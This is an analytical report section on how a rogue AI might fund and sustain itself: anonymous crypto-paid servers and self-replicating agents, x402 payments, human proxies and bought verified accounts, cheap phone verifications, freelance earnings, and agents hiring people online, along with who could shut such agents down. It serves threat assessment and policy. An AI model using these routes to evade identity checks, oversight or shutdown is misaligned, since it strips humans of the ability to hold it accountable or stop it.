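The results apply less well where someone has to see the applicant. A notary or lawyer certifying a copy of a passport normally compares the document with the person who brings it, and some banks require a visit to a branch. An AI can't meet either requirement by sending more emails, so it needs a human proxy. Video checks are a weaker obstacle because they depend on telling a real face from a generated one.

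Requiring a person to appear also limits how quickly accounts can be opened. If one proxy could visit five branches a day, opening a thousand accounts would take 200 working days, and staff might well begin to recognise the visitor. The requirement would also take up honest customers' time. If a million applicants each spent two hours on the trip, they would spend two million hours in total, about six times the staff time that Commerce's figures imply for checking them online. People far from a branch would spend longer.

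## A cloud service that sells servers to AI agents without identity checks

An AI that cannot visit a bank branch to prove its identity could look for sellers that do not require identity checks. In February 2026 the Canadian AI engineer Sigil Wen presented one such service, Conway Cloud, which rents servers and sells access to AI models to agents that pay from a crypto wallet. It came with Automaton, an open-source agent designed to earn enough to pay its own bills there. In theory, the two let an agent earn money and buy the computing it needs to keep running, all without an identity check. But the few agents with published accounts earned little or nothing, and Conway Cloud depends on companies that could cut it off.

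### What the makers claim

The code page for Conway Research's *Automaton* describes the agent as the first AI that can cover its own costs, copy itself and improve itself without human involvement. *The Internet Is Being Rebuilt for Machines*, from the investor newsletter Banyan Hill, reported that the project's website claimed the first such agent was already running and earning money.

A person still has to start the program by installing it, naming it, writing its first instruction and entering their own wallet address as its creator. The program then generates a new wallet and uses it to get an access key for Conway Cloud. The key lets it rent a server, register a web domain and use models from companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Conway Research advertises this as "No human account setup required."

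The access key works like an account, since Conway could record what each key buys and cancel the key. But Conway doesn't have the name of a person behind it.

When the agent has plenty of money, it uses the most capable models. As its balance falls, it switches to a cheaper model and drops less important tasks, then cuts its use of models to a minimum while it looks for income. It stops when the balance reaches zero. A successful agent can rent another server, put money in a second wallet and start a copy of itself on the new server.

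Conway Research also gives every agent three ranked rules. The first forbids harm, even if the agent would otherwise run out of money, and the others forbid spam, fraud and deception. The creator has the right to inspect everything the agent does. The agent cannot edit these rules, but the code is open source, so anyone who downloads it can change them before starting the program.

An Automaton with an attentive creator is not a rogue AI, but an AI without such a creator could presumably buy servers from Conway Cloud on the same terms.

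### Use and earnings

TBPN Digest's *Sigil Wen's Web 4.0* (2026) summarises an interview in which Wen claimed that thousands of agents were already running. He said he was loading server credits $1,000 at a time, the agents were using them up within minutes, and he had reached the limit on his personal credit cards. BestHub's *Automaton* reports, without a source, that more than 18,000 agents were registered within days of the launch. Neither number shows how many agents did useful work. Generating a wallet is free, so one person could register hundreds of agents.

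The credit cards are probably the most informative detail. A growing business can need cash even when its customers pay, but Wen was describing credits he had bought himself. The service sold servers without checking its customers' identities, but it ran at least partly on credit cards in its founder's name.

Accounts of single agents are not encouraging either. vmxd's *An AI Agent Spent $39 and Earned $0. The Engineering Was Real* describes a user's 14-day run of an unnamed project whose advertised purpose matches Automaton's. The agent completed 276 goals, spent $39.26 running its model and earned nothing. Many of the goals were sales material for customers who did not exist, such as lists of prospects and batches of proposals. The run cost only $2.80 a day, so a very small income would have covered it. vmxd admired the engineering but thought the agent lacked customers, which a wallet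 does not provide.

Tiphis published *Surviving as an AI Agent*, purportedly an agent's own account of more than 230 hours on Conway Cloud. The agent had about $7.61 in credits left and had started 371 child agents, all of which had stopped. They were short-lived workers, so their end does not show that replication failed, but the account mentions no copy that supported itself. It lists several ways to earn money, including tips for articles, but gives no earnings for any of them.

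Agents outside Conway have had similar trouble. According to the blog samiopenlife, an agent spent $2,370 and earned $50 in 79 days, about 2 percent of its costs. In *I Paid an AI Agent $8 to Write About its 'Life'*, Bronsdon (2026) describes buying a piece of writing after a philosopher at Google DeepMind posted an email from an agent looking for freelance work. His $8 would cover eight hours of model access at the $24 a day used in earlier examples. He paid partly out of curiosity, and such demand may not last once these emails are common.

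These few self-reports cannot establish that no agent makes a profit. Wen suggested that successful agents keep quiet about their methods, as human traders do. That is plausible, but one audited set of accounts would have been the project's best advertisement and need not have revealed any methods.

It is unclear whether Conway Cloud was still selling servers in October 2026. *Autonomy vs. Guardrails*, an early review by Bankless, said nobody had yet verified that the service could deliver at meaningful scale. At least one early user saw a new server disappear from the dashboard and could not buy credits there.

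### How an x402 payment works

Most online services expect a buyer to register, add a payment method and collect an access key. Papper explains in *Announcing Cloudflare Wallets* that agents often struggle with this because they have no stable identifier to register with and no payment method of their own. The crypto exchange Coinbase started the x402 protocol, which removes the registration. It builds on "402 Payment Required", a reply that the web's designers defined in the 1990s but hardly anybody used.

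The internet company Cloudflare describes the exchange between buyer and seller, which has four steps:

1. The buyer's software requests something, such as an hour on a server or an answer from a model.
2. The seller's server replies with a price, the token it accepts, the blockchain network to use and the address to pay.
3. The buyer's software sends the request again with a signed payment, usually in a stablecoin, a crypto token meant to hold the value of a currency such as the dollar. The signature proves that whoever holds the wallet's key approved this amount for this address.
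4. The seller checks the signature, collects the payment on the blockchain and delivers what the buyer ordered, with a receipt.

The seller can leave checking and collecting payments to an outside company called a facilitator. The protocol never requires a name, whereas a bank has to issue a card or open an account for a named person or company before any payment can be made with it.

A cardholder can dispute a charge weeks later, and a cloud customer who pays in arrears may never pay, so sellers have commercial reasons to know who the customer is. Stablecoin payments are final and arrive before delivery, so a seller who skips the identity check no longer risks going unpaid. The remaining reasons for a check are the law and the seller's own concern about harm. Paying in advance also limits the operator's losses. The agent that tried to join the hobbyist network DN42 left its operator with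 a bill of $6,531, whereas an agent paying through x402 would have stopped when its wallet was empty.

Payments through x402 need not be anonymous. Circle, which issues the stablecoin USDC, offers a wallet for agents that requires a login code sent by email and acceptance of its terms. PYMNTS's *Crypto Wallets Just Got Rebuilt for a World Run by AI* describes a payment service from Amazon's cloud business in which developers connect a wallet and set a spending limit for each session. In both cases a developer or user is involved from the start, whereas with Conway the agent generates its own wallet and the seller accepts it.

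Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, found that x402 was in early deployment and had no formal standard, and considered a rival from the payment companies Stripe and Tempo more mature. BlockEden.xyz, which sells blockchain services, reports in *MoonPay's Open Wallet Standard* (2026) that nearly 500,000 active AI wallets make around $600 million a year in x402 payments, but it gives no way to verify these figures. If they are right, the average wallet spends about $3.30 a day, far below the $24 that continuous model access costs in the earlier example or the $480 for eight GPUs.

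### Who is legally the customer

An AI agent does not become a customer in law by paying from its own wallet. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (Gong, 2026) treats the legal principal, the party the agent acts for, as a human or an institution even when software carries out every step. This is compatible with the US federal E-Sign Act of 2000, under which software can form a binding contract as long as its action is legally attributable to the person the contract binds.

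For an ordinary Automaton, that person would probably be the creator, who wrote its first instruction and gave it money. It is harder to say who that person would be for a copy that another copy started, with its own wallet and no instructions from anyone. A court might still hold the original creator responsible for starting the process, if it could identify them.

It would be even harder to enforce a contract with an AI that had escaped from a laboratory, because the laboratory never authorised the purchase and would deny being the buyer. There might be no buyer who could sue the seller or be sued. The seller might not mind, since it would already have been paid.

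Know-your-customer rules require a company to identify its customer, but it is unclear what a company should do when all it can see is a cryptographic key. The US Commerce Department's 2024 proposal counted only people and entities as customers, so it would have required cloud providers to identify the person or entity behind the wallet. Without such a rule, sellers can decide for themselves whether to do so. PYMNTS notes that responsibility for an agent's bad purchase is also unsettled, because fraud and compliance rules were written for human buyers.

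### Who could still cut an agent off

Converting between ordinary money and stablecoins usually happens at an exchange. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) explain in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* that, in the US, FinCEN's 2013 guidance separates people who only use virtual currency from those who exchange or administer it. Only exchangers and administrators count as money transmitters, which have to run anti-money-laundering programmes, so exchanges identify their customers. In the EU, exchanges also have to pass on the names of the payer and recipient when they send crypto to one another.

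An agent that earns and spends stablecoins never has to use an exchange, but the people it deals with usually do. Its clients need to get coins from somewhere, and Conway presumably needs dollars for servers and electricity. The early user who could not buy credits through the dashboard funded the agent by sending USDC from Coinbase, which checks identity. Investigators could therefore use exchange records to find an agent's funders or suppliers, but only if they already knew which wallet to look at.

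A stablecoin's issuer has a more direct power, because it can make coins in somebody else's wallet unusable. Circle did this in August 2022 to addresses that the US Treasury had sanctioned along with the crypto-mixing service Tornado Cash. The GENIUS Act, the US stablecoin law that President Trump signed in July 2025, requires the issuers it covers to be able to freeze, seize or destroy coins, or block their transfer, when lawfully ordered to. These issuers also count as financial institutions under the Bank Secrecy Act and must identify their account holders. Someone who receives coins from another user is not normally an account holder, so an agent could hold USDC for years without Circle having to learn who owned it.

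The act left the details of issuers' anti-money-laundering duties to Treasury rules, adapted to each issuer's size and complexity. It gave regulators until 18 July 2026 to write the rules. The act takes effect 120 days after the main federal regulators issue their final rules, or on 18 January 2027 if that comes first. For most of 2026, issuers have therefore frozen coins under older sanctions law, court orders and their own terms.

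Freezing a wallet address hurts an agent less than closing its verified account. Replacing a working account cost $800 in the first section's example, but a new wallet is free, so the agent loses only what the address held. For a system that rents eight GPUs and holds one day's expenses, that is $480. The issuer also needs to know which address to freeze, and a lawful order takes time to obtain. Freezing would be more effective against a large rogue system that had saved millions of dollars for a big purchase.

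The operator of the cloud service can cancel an agent's access key or switch off its server. No general American rule requires the operator to identify customers, since the Commerce proposal is not in force. Sanctions law can penalise American sellers for serving a sanctioned person even if they did not know, which gives them some reason to screen wallets. The 2022 order would require a service with machines in India to register customers' names. It is unclear who would answer to a regulator for Conway, because Wen had announced no corporate entity when he gave the interview.

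The operator also depends on other companies. Wen wrote that he had bought more physical servers for Conway Cloud, and these need a building, electricity and a network connection. A data centre in India would have to register Conway, though not Conway's customers. American law imposes no comparable duty, so an American host's authority over Conway would come mainly from its contract and any court order it receives.

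Such a host can stop thousands of customers at once. In May 2026 Railway, a company that runs other people's software, had a platform-wide outage. In *Trial time consumed during Platform Outage*, a complaint on Railway's forum, the customer taulespueyo blames the outage on Google Cloud suspending Railway's account. If that is right, Google's decision stopped programs whose owners had no dispute with Google and may not have known that they depended on it. If Conway Cloud's host withdrew, every agent on Conway Cloud would likewise stop, including the lawful ones.

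Model companies can also restrict these agents. Conway advertised access to Claude and GPT models, and Anthropic and OpenAI can close the accounts that a reseller uses to buy access. Cryptoast's *Un agent IA autonome qui « finance sa propre existence » avec x402 ?* reports that Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, thought the project's talk of sovereignty was inconsistent with its use of models run by large, centralised companies. Conway also offered Kimi K2.5, whose weights are public, so closing its Anthropic and OpenAI accounts would make its agents less capable but might not stop them.

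### Whether a wallet replaces a human sponsor

*The Agent Economy* (2026) argues that agents depend on human sponsors until they can hold and spend money themselves. An agent with its own wallet could set aside part of its income for computing power and part for hiring specialised agents. It could rent GPUs through decentralised networks, where many separate owners offer machines under a shared blockchain protocol. No single sponsor could then shut the agent down by withdrawing a card or password.

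Allen and colleagues reply, much as Qu and colleagues do, that administrators can still shut down the servers agents run on. This is correct about any one machine, because a blockchain can protect an agent's money from its host but can't stop the host from turning the machine off.

It is less certain that anybody would use the switch. The administrator has to know that a program is a rogue AI and want to stop it, and a service that advertises to agents may be slow to act. Allen and colleagues discuss trusted execution environments, which are sealed parts of a chip that protect software from tampering and leaks. These hide a program's contents from the owner of the machine, which would make monitoring harder, but the owner could still turn the machine off.

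Decentralised networks make the reply weaker in principle, because an agent with copies on many owners' machines would have to be shut down on each one separately. For now this is mostly a future possibility. Allen and colleagues find that mainstream AI has yet to seriously adopt decentralised infrastructure, and that its supporters have not rigorously compared its costs with those of ordinary providers. However, they include unstoppable autonomous agents among the threats that researchers still need to assess for realism.

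When a sponsor leaves, an agent can still spend the money in a wallet it controls, whereas a card stops working once its owner cancels it or stops paying. Suppose a creator puts $10,000 in an agent's wallet and then loses interest. An agent that spends $24 a day could continue for about 417 days without earning anything, and a system with eight GPUs could continue for about 21 days. The poor earnings of Automaton and similar agents are only partly reassuring, since an agent with a generous or careless backer does not have to break even.

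Buterin objected to the project's whole direction. According to Bankless, he considers it a mistake to lengthen the feedback loop between humans and AI, and wants Ethereum to supply guardrails for agents. Wen answers that developers should build such systems in the open, where others can watch how they behave. Openness does help outsiders find faults, as the published report of the 14-day run shows. But it does less to justify selling servers to agents whose creators nobody can identify, because seeing a failure is not much use if there is no one to ask to stop it.

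### Know your agent

Companies that want to sell to AI agents and still know who is responsible could instead use "know your agent", a proposed set of checks that tie an agent to a responsible person, a stated authority and spending limits. Gong includes it among the ways to keep someone accountable when software acts for others. The table divides it into five checks and compares a company's purchasing agent with an AI that has no honest principal.

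| Check | What the seller wants to know | Company's purchasing agent | AI with no honest principal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Which agent is this, and who is responsible for it? | A company the seller can contact | An unknown key, or a human proxy's name |
| Capability | What can it do, and who has tested it? | The developer's test results | Its own description of itself |
| Authority | What may it buy, and for how much? | A signed mandate with a spending limit | No mandate, or one it wrote itself |
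| Provenance | Who built it, and has anyone altered it? | A signed record of model and software | Copied or altered software |
| Recourse | Who pays if something goes wrong? | The company or its insurer | Whatever is left in the wallet |

These checks would be most useful against an agent whose honest principal has lost control of it. The principal could revoke the mandate, and every seller that checked mandates would stop serving the agent. Even before anyone noticed a problem, the spending limit would contain the damage, as it could have done for the DN42 agent. But a mandate covers only purchases made under it. No mandate issued to the OpenAI model that spent test tokens from a stranger's wallet would have controlled the key it used.

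An AI with no honest principal has no mandate that anyone could revoke, and it would fail most of the checks. A seller that required all five would turn it away unless a human proxy vouched for it, in which case the police would at least have a name. A seller that treated the checks as optional would learn only that the agent was unknown. A partial check can establish very little. In Automaton, for example, each agent registers itself under ERC-8004, a draft Ethereum standard for agent identity, which lets sellers recognise the same wallet again. The entry does not establish who created the agent, and an agent with a bad record could register a new wallet.

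Know-your-agent checks therefore stop an AI of this kind only to the extent that sellers refuse agents that fail them. Suppose 95 percent of sellers demanded all five checks and the rest demanded none. An agent choosing sellers at random would find a willing one after 20 attempts on average, and software can make 20 requests in seconds. The remaining 5 percent might have few GPUs, in which case the checks would limit a large rogue system more than a small one.

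Refusing every unknown agent would also exclude lawful ones. A student's home-made agent might have no test results, no insurer and no signed record of its software, and would look much like a rogue AI to an automated check. A seller could accept weaker evidence for small purchases, such as proof that the agent acts for some human, but a small rogue system could also get what it needs through small purchases.

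Sellers have little commercial reason to be strict. Gong aims to widen the range of tasks that people can safely hand to agents, which only requires that careful buyers and careful sellers can find each other. A seller that receives final payment in advance loses a sale each time it refuses an unknown agent, and it gains almost nothing in return unless a law, a host or a model company holds it responsible for what its customers do.

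## North Korean IT workers, sold accounts and AI agents that hire people online

The agents on Conway Cloud had wallets but hardly any customers. Employers and freelance platforms have plenty of paid work, but they usually want to know who will do it. North Korean programmers have dealt with this obstacle for years, and they are the closest human parallel to a rogue AI trying to earn wages. They work remotely, many are skilled, and sanctions bar companies from paying them, so they apply under other people's names.

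North Korean IT workers are an imperfect model for a rogue AI. They can appear on camera, and their government supplies managers and money launderers. A rogue AI would have neither advantage, though it could apply for far more jobs at once.

### The size of the North Korean scheme

North Korea's government places teams of IT workers in countries such as China, Russia and Laos, and reportedly keeps most of what they earn. In March 2026, the U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Sanctions Facilitators of DPRK IT Worker Fraud Targeting U.S. Businesses* estimated that the workers brought in nearly $800 million in 2024. SecurityWeek estimated that about 3,000 workers abroad and 1,000 in North Korea earned $250 million to $600 million a year.

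These figures are hard to reconcile. If 4,000 workers earned $800 million, they averaged $200,000 each. That seems high, given that some individuals have earned up to $300,000 a year, according to the Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme*. In October 2026 the Treasury sanctioned six workers in Russia who had together generated more than $750,000 since 2025, or roughly $70,000 a year each, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *US Sanctions Facilitators Of North Korean IT Worker Schemes Targeting Businesses* (2026). There may be many more than 4,000 workers, or the official total may be too high.

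An income of $70,000 a year is about $190 a day. An AI earning that much could easily pay the $24 a day that model access costs in the earlier example, but it would need two or three such jobs to rent a server with eight GPUs.

### The prosecutions of Christina Chapman and the Wangs

Christina Chapman ran a "laptop farm" for North Korean IT workers at her home in Arizona. Employers sent computers there for people they believed were new American staff, and the workers used the machines from abroad. According to the IRS's *Arizona woman sentenced for $17M information technology worker fraud scheme* (2025), she helped the workers get jobs at 309 US companies, including a car maker and a major television network. The scheme used 68 stolen identities and brought in more than $17 million. In July 2025 a judge sentenced her to 102 months in prison.

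The 68 people also suffered, because much of the income was reported to the tax and social security authorities in their names. Chapman had to pay a judgment of $176,850, which Fortune (2025) describes as the amount she had charged the North Koreans. Her fee was therefore about 1 percent of the revenue.

Kejia Wang and Zhenxing Wang, both of New Jersey, received prison sentences of 108 and 92 months in April 2026. The Justice Department says their scheme used the identities of at least 80 Americans to get IT workers jobs at more than 100 companies between about 2021 and October 2024, and earned over $5 million for North Korea. They formed shell companies to make the workers appear to belong to American businesses. They and four other American helpers received nearly $700,000, about 14 percent of the revenue.

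American prosecutors mostly catch the helpers. Eight other people indicted in the Wang case were still at large when the two men were sentenced. Sanctions can name people the police cannot arrest, but those people can still act through others. The U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Sanctions Clandestine IT Worker Network Funding the DPRK's Weapons Programs* announced sanctions on Kim Se Un in July 2025. In March 2026 the department sanctioned Do Phi Khanh, who it said acts as Kim's proxy and likely lets Kim open bank accounts with Do's identity. A bank that screened customers for Kim's name would have missed an account opened in Do's name.

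Prison sentences like these may deter some human proxies. Chapman earned less than $21,000 for each year of her sentence, which few people would accept if they knew in advance. But the FBI warns that some American helpers do not know what they are taking part in, so the threat of prison does little to discourage them.

### Which checks failed and what exposed the workers

In many of these cases, the employer checked a real person who was not the one doing the work. The identity document, the employment history and the address where the employer sent the laptop all belonged to an American, so a background check could be accurate and still come back clean. Interviews did not reliably reveal the substitution either, because one person sometimes passes the interview and another does the job, according to the FBI.

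Some employers also relied on others to check applicants. In Lyngaas (2026), *Two Americans sentenced to prison for North Korean tech worker scheme*, Michael Barnhart of the security company DTEX says that a growing number of staffing agencies unknowingly vouch for these workers and claim to have done background checks. Each company in the chain can then assume that another has met the applicant.

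Most signs that expose the workers appear after hiring. The Hacker News' *OFAC Sanctions DPRK IT Worker Network Funding WMD Programs* (2026) describes a suspected North Korean whom a company hired on 15 August 2025 to work on its sales data. The company dismissed the worker ten days later because of consistent logins from China. In the first section's example, an account that lasts ten days adds $80 a day to an AI's expenses. The Wangs' scheme lasted more than three years, although individual jobs may have been much shorter.

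Governments have published longer lists of warning signs. *Alert to Countries, Companies, and Other Entities Regarding North Korean IT Workers* (2026), published through IC3, the FBI's internet crime centre, advises platforms to look for several accounts opened with one identity document, a payment account in a different name, frequent changes of bank details and unnaturally long working hours. It advises employers to be wary of a worker who refuses video meetings or whose account several people seem to be using.

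An AI would not necessarily log in from China or make the language mistakes the alert mentions. It would have more trouble avoiding the payment-related signs, because wages have to go to an account in somebody's name unless the employer pays in crypto. An AI that worked around the clock would also stand out, unless it limited its hours and earned less.

The alert recommends in-person interviews, and the FBI suggests fingerprinting or drug tests that the worker must attend. Proxies weaken both measures because, according to the alert, they sometimes meet clients in person to win their trust.

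AI is already doing some of the work in these jobs. The Hacker News' *U.S. Treasury Sanctions DPRK IT-Worker Scheme* (2025) quotes Anthropic as saying that operators did not appear able to write code or communicate professionally without its Claude model, yet passed technical interviews and satisfied their employers. Anthropic could see how these people used Claude, but it relied on public reporting for the claim that they worked at large companies. If its description is right, some employers were already paying people for work that depended on an AI.

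### Verified accounts for sale

The North Korean cases mostly involve stolen identities, but in the market for verified accounts, the identity's owner often cooperates. The owner passes the check with a genuine document and then lets somebody else do the work. A better document check would not detect this arrangement, which is the simplest form of human proxy.

The advocacy group AlgorithmWatch investigated this market in *Scams and Shadow Workers*, focusing on Outlier, which is owned by Scale AI and hires people to write and grade material for training AI models. Outlier pays according to local wages, so the same work earns much more on a European or American account than on a Kenyan or Indian one. People in low-wage countries can buy an account from a high-wage country, or do the work for the account's owner in return for part of the pay.

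A reporter posing as a Spanish resident found a WhatsApp group of about 1,000 members where sellers advertised accounts. One man wanted to open an Outlier account using the reporter's identity and claimed to obtain ten accounts a day. The reporter stopped when Outlier asked for a photo of an identity document, so it is unknown whether the account would have passed the identity check.

Another seller asked $70 for an account said to pay $35 an hour. The reporter paid, then paid another $30 for a supposed extra. The seller delivered nothing and demanded $50 more, so the $70 is only an asking price. An AI trying to buy an account could lose its money in the same way, and would have difficulty reporting the fraud to the police.

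In a second test, AlgorithmWatch posed as an account owner offering a worker 40 percent of the earnings. One Kenyan who replied said a Canadian owner gave him 50 percent. Another, who said he managed a team, complained that Outlier had blocked 40 of his accounts for reasons he could not work out. He could have been exaggerating, but his complaint suggests that monitoring had become a real obstacle for people like him. Outlier told AlgorithmWatch that every contributor must pass identity verification and that it watches for suspicious behaviour, but it did not say directly whether the people who sign up are the ones who do the work.

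A proxy who takes a share of the income changes the break-even condition from the first section:

revenue × (1 − proxy's share) ≥ running costs

The table applies this to the running costs of $480 a day for eight GPUs and $24 a day for model access.

| Arrangement | Proxy's share | Daily revenue needed with eight GPUs | Daily revenue needed with model access only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chapman's fee | about 1% | $485 | $24 |
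| The Wangs and four other helpers | about 14% | $558 | $28 |
| Canadian account described to AlgorithmWatch | 50% | $960 | $48 |
| AlgorithmWatch's own offer | 60% | $1,200 | $60 |

Chapman's share was low partly because she served many workers at once, and other intermediaries may have taken money too. If an AI shares its income with a proxy, it doesn't have to pay for an account in advance, but the proxy controls the money. Employers paid some of the North Koreans' wages into Chapman's own accounts, and she passed the money on. A proxy working for an AI could keep everything the AI earned, and would have even less to fear than Chapman did because the AI could not appear in court.

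### The price of a phone check

Many websites require new users only to enter a code sent to a phone. Vendors sell the use of phone numbers to receive these codes, and the Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index tracks their prices. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025), the journal article behind the index, covers 197 countries and more than 500 platforms.

The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* gives average prices for the year to July 2025:

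| Country | Average price of one phone verification |
|---|---|
| Japan | $4.93 |
| Australia | $3.24 |
| United States | $0.26 |
| United Kingdom | $0.10 |
| Russia | $0.08 |

The researchers attribute the high prices in Japan and Australia to the cost of SIM cards and to rules that require photo identification. This is fairly good evidence that an identity rule in one market can raise the price of a fake account in another, even if the website changes nothing. But even in Japan the price is under $5, about 1 percent of the cost of renting eight GPUs for a day.

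When the researchers tried to verify US Facebook accounts, phone numbers from one large vendor worked 21 percent of the time, and those from another worked more than 90 percent of the time. At the average American price, a working verification would cost about $1.24 from the first vendor and $0.29 from the second. An account that needed only a phone code would add almost nothing to an AI's expenses, even if the account lasted only a day.

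The $70 asking price for an Outlier account is about 270 times the average American price of a phone verification. This suggests that checking documents raises costs much more than checking phone numbers, but the ratio doesn't measure the difference, because the two products are not the same and the account's seller was probably a fraud.

Sellers can respond to one country's ban by serving other countries, as with India's rules on servers. Russia banned people from registering accounts for third parties, and by September 2025 vendors had suspended sales of Russian verifications, but those operating from Russia continued to sell verifications for other countries. In April 2025, the UK banned SIM farms, the banks of phone cards that supply these codes. The researchers hope to use their index to measure the effect.

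### What Upwork and Fiverr require

Upwork and Fiverr, two of the largest freelance platforms, rely on more than a phone code. Under their 2025 rules, Upwork could require a government identity document and a live check by selfie or video, and Fiverr could ask sellers for similar proof. Both prohibited people from selling their accounts. An account holder had to be a person or a business, so the rules did not allow an AI to register as itself.

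Upwork and Fiverr both let freelancers use AI tools for the work itself, subject to what the client had agreed to. Upwork restricted bots that operate an account, such as those that send proposals automatically. Fiverr went further in February 2025 by introducing a service that lets selected freelancers offer clients an AI model trained on the freelancer's past work.

These rules keep an identified person responsible while allowing an AI to do much of the work. A platform may be unable to tell a freelancer who uses an AI agent from a human proxy who fronts for a rogue AI, because both have verified accounts and deliver files that a machine produced. The two differ in who decides what to do and who controls the money, but the platform sees little of either. It can see where it sends the payment, but the proxy may pass the money on afterwards.

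### What an AI could earn

A rogue AI with a working account would still have to produce work that clients accept. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Remote Labor Index* with 240 freelance projects, most of which they bought from people on Upwork. The projects cover 23 types of work, including architecture, video, game development and data analysis. Each includes the original instructions, any files the freelancer received and the finished product. The median time a person took to complete a project was 11.5 hours. The median cost was $200 and the mean was $632.60.

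An AI agent receives the instructions and files and must complete the whole project. Trained human judges compare its work with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass, and the best agent's rate in October 2025 was 2.5 percent.

By July 2026 the best rate had risen to 15.8 percent, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Anthropic's Fable 5 achieved this rate, while Anthropic's Opus 4.8 reached 8.3 percent and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 reached 6.3 percent. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 464*, and The Decoder give 16.1 percent for Fable 5. Part of the improvement came from better software around the models.

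At the median price of $200 and a 15.8 percent acceptance rate, an AI would earn an average of about $32 per project attempted. It would have to attempt 15 projects a day to rent eight GPUs, but fewer than one a day to pay $24 a day for model access. At the 2025 acceptance rate of 2.5 percent, it would have earned only $5 per attempt and needed 96 attempts a day for the GPUs or about five for model access. These figures exclude platform fees, the proxy's share and the cost of running the model on failed attempts.

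An AI that delivered every project it attempted would disappoint about five clients in six, and its account would probably soon have terrible reviews. It would do better if it could recognise its failures and deliver only good work. New accounts also start at a disadvantage. Mazeika and colleagues recruited freelancers who had, on average, done 89 earlier jobs and earned $23,364 over 2,341 hours. That is about $10 an hour, a modest income despite their established records.

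The index could overstate or understate an AI's earning power. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, caution that its tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained, so a high score would not mean that AI could take over a whole occupation. Mazeika and colleagues also left out projects that require interaction with people, which is a large part of many jobs. But the index could understate earning power because they left out back-end programming, which was hard to judge on their system, and because a rogue AI could specialise in whatever it did best.

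A salaried job may also be easier for an AI to keep than a series of fixed-price projects. An employer may keep paying a mediocre worker for some time, whereas a freelance client can reject a single bad delivery. This could help explain how the North Korean operators kept jobs with Claude's help in 2025, when the best agent completed only 2.5 percent of freelance projects. They also had people who could correct the AI's mistakes and attend meetings.

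### AI agents that hire people

An AI can also hire people through these markets. In February 2026, a website called RentAHuman opened to let AI agents hire people for physical and online tasks. Within two weeks it claimed 539,000 registered workers.

*Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) covers all 303 job offers that were publicly visible on 20 February. Of these, 99 came through channels meant for software and 204 through the ordinary website, where an automated program could also have posted them. Posting through software does not prove that an AI made the decision, since a person can write a script or tell an agent what to post. One account posted 20 jobs with a median gap of 28 seconds, which suggests that the posting was automated but not that an AI was acting independently.

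The two researchers separately labelled every offer and sorted the suspicious ones into six categories.

| Category | Offers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering or checking information | 12 | Phoning a public library to confirm its opening hours |
| Account fraud | 8 | Creating email accounts in bulk |
| Social media manipulation | 5 | Following a page for $1 |
| Referral fraud | 5 | Registering at a crypto exchange through a referral link |
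| Posing as someone else | 4 | Attending job interviews under another person's profile |
| Help with login codes | 1 | Assistance with one-time codes |

Some of these are much less worrying than the category names suggest. Asking when a library opens, for example, is an ordinary request. Mehta and Deshkumar warn that the counts are small. The counts are also somewhat inconsistent, because the categories contain 35 offers while the paper's test of screening rules includes 51 cases of abuse. Neither number would make the site unusually bad, since earlier research cited in the paper found that about 30 percent of jobs on Freelancer.com, an ordinary platform with human clients, involved abuse such as creating accounts or solving CAPTCHAs.

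Two of the offers directly concern identity checks. One promised $150 for each verified account at a financial platform and received 35 applications. The other offered $60 an hour, for an estimated total of $1,800, to someone who would represent a software engineer's profile in interviews and daily meetings. It came through the ordinary website, so a person probably posted it. A similar offer from the same poster received 72 applications.

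The first section's example assumed that a working account cost $800. At $150, an account that lasted 20 days would add $7.50 a day to an AI's expenses, and one that lasted two days would add $75. But these are offers, not completed sales. The paper reports that clients had filled 0.8 percent of available places, and it does not report that anybody handed over a financial account. The applications are evidence that people will consider such work, but weaker evidence that an AI can rely on them to do it.

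In-person checks would also be less of an obstacle to an AI that hired many people. One proxy who visited five bank branches a day would need 200 working days to open 1,000 accounts, while 100 proxies would need only two. However, any of the 100 could go to the police, take the money or keep control of the accounts they opened.

### The unidentified client

Checking workers more carefully would not have stopped any of these offers, because the workers are real people who can prove who they are, and the risk comes from whoever is paying them. A worker's verification badge could help a rogue AI, because it gives some assurance that the worker exists and is the person shown in the profile.

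Workers on RentAHuman could not tell who was hiring them. The site labelled the client "human" in 300 of the 303 offers, including all 99 that came through software channels. One account had used three different names. A worker sees only one task and may not know its purpose, so someone hired to open an account or make a phone call could be helping with a fraud.

The worker may also go unpaid. One of the researchers applied for a task to follow an Instagram page, did it and sent proof, but the client never accepted the application or paid. The site held clients' payments until a task was complete, but this did not protect someone who did the work before being accepted.

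Mehta and Deshkumar propose that the marketplace limit how fast a client can post, require human approval for risky jobs, screen the text of offers, and tell workers accurately whether software posted an offer. They also propose that the protocol connecting AI models to the marketplace require a person's approval before an agent hires anyone for a high-risk task.

The researchers tested seven simple screening rules on their collection of 303 offers. The rules flagged 52 offers, of which the researchers considered 51 abusive and one harmless. The rules would probably be less accurate in practice, because the researchers wrote them after labelling the same offers. They acknowledge that a careful client could reword an offer to avoid the rules.

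None of the four safeguards would identify the client. A rogue AI has no honest user who could refuse approval, and a proxy could approve whatever the AI wanted. To find out who is responsible, the marketplace would have to check its clients' identities, as a bank does, or run the know-your-agent checks described earlier.

That would be expensive for small jobs. The median offer on RentAHuman was $25 per worker, less than the $39 that the US Commerce Department estimated for checking one cloud customer. A marketplace could spread the cost over a client's later jobs, or identify only clients who want help with accounts, interviews or identity checks. The second approach would inconvenience fewer people, but it depends on recognising those jobs from their descriptions.

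### The burden on freelancers in poorer countries

Several of the warning signs for North Korean workers also fit honest freelancers in poorer countries. The governments' alert mentions low rates, awkward translated English, requests for crypto, and several accounts on one internet address. An honest freelancer may charge less because living costs are lower, use translation software, or share a connection with relatives or other customers at an internet café. Some ask for crypto because payment services do not operate where they live.

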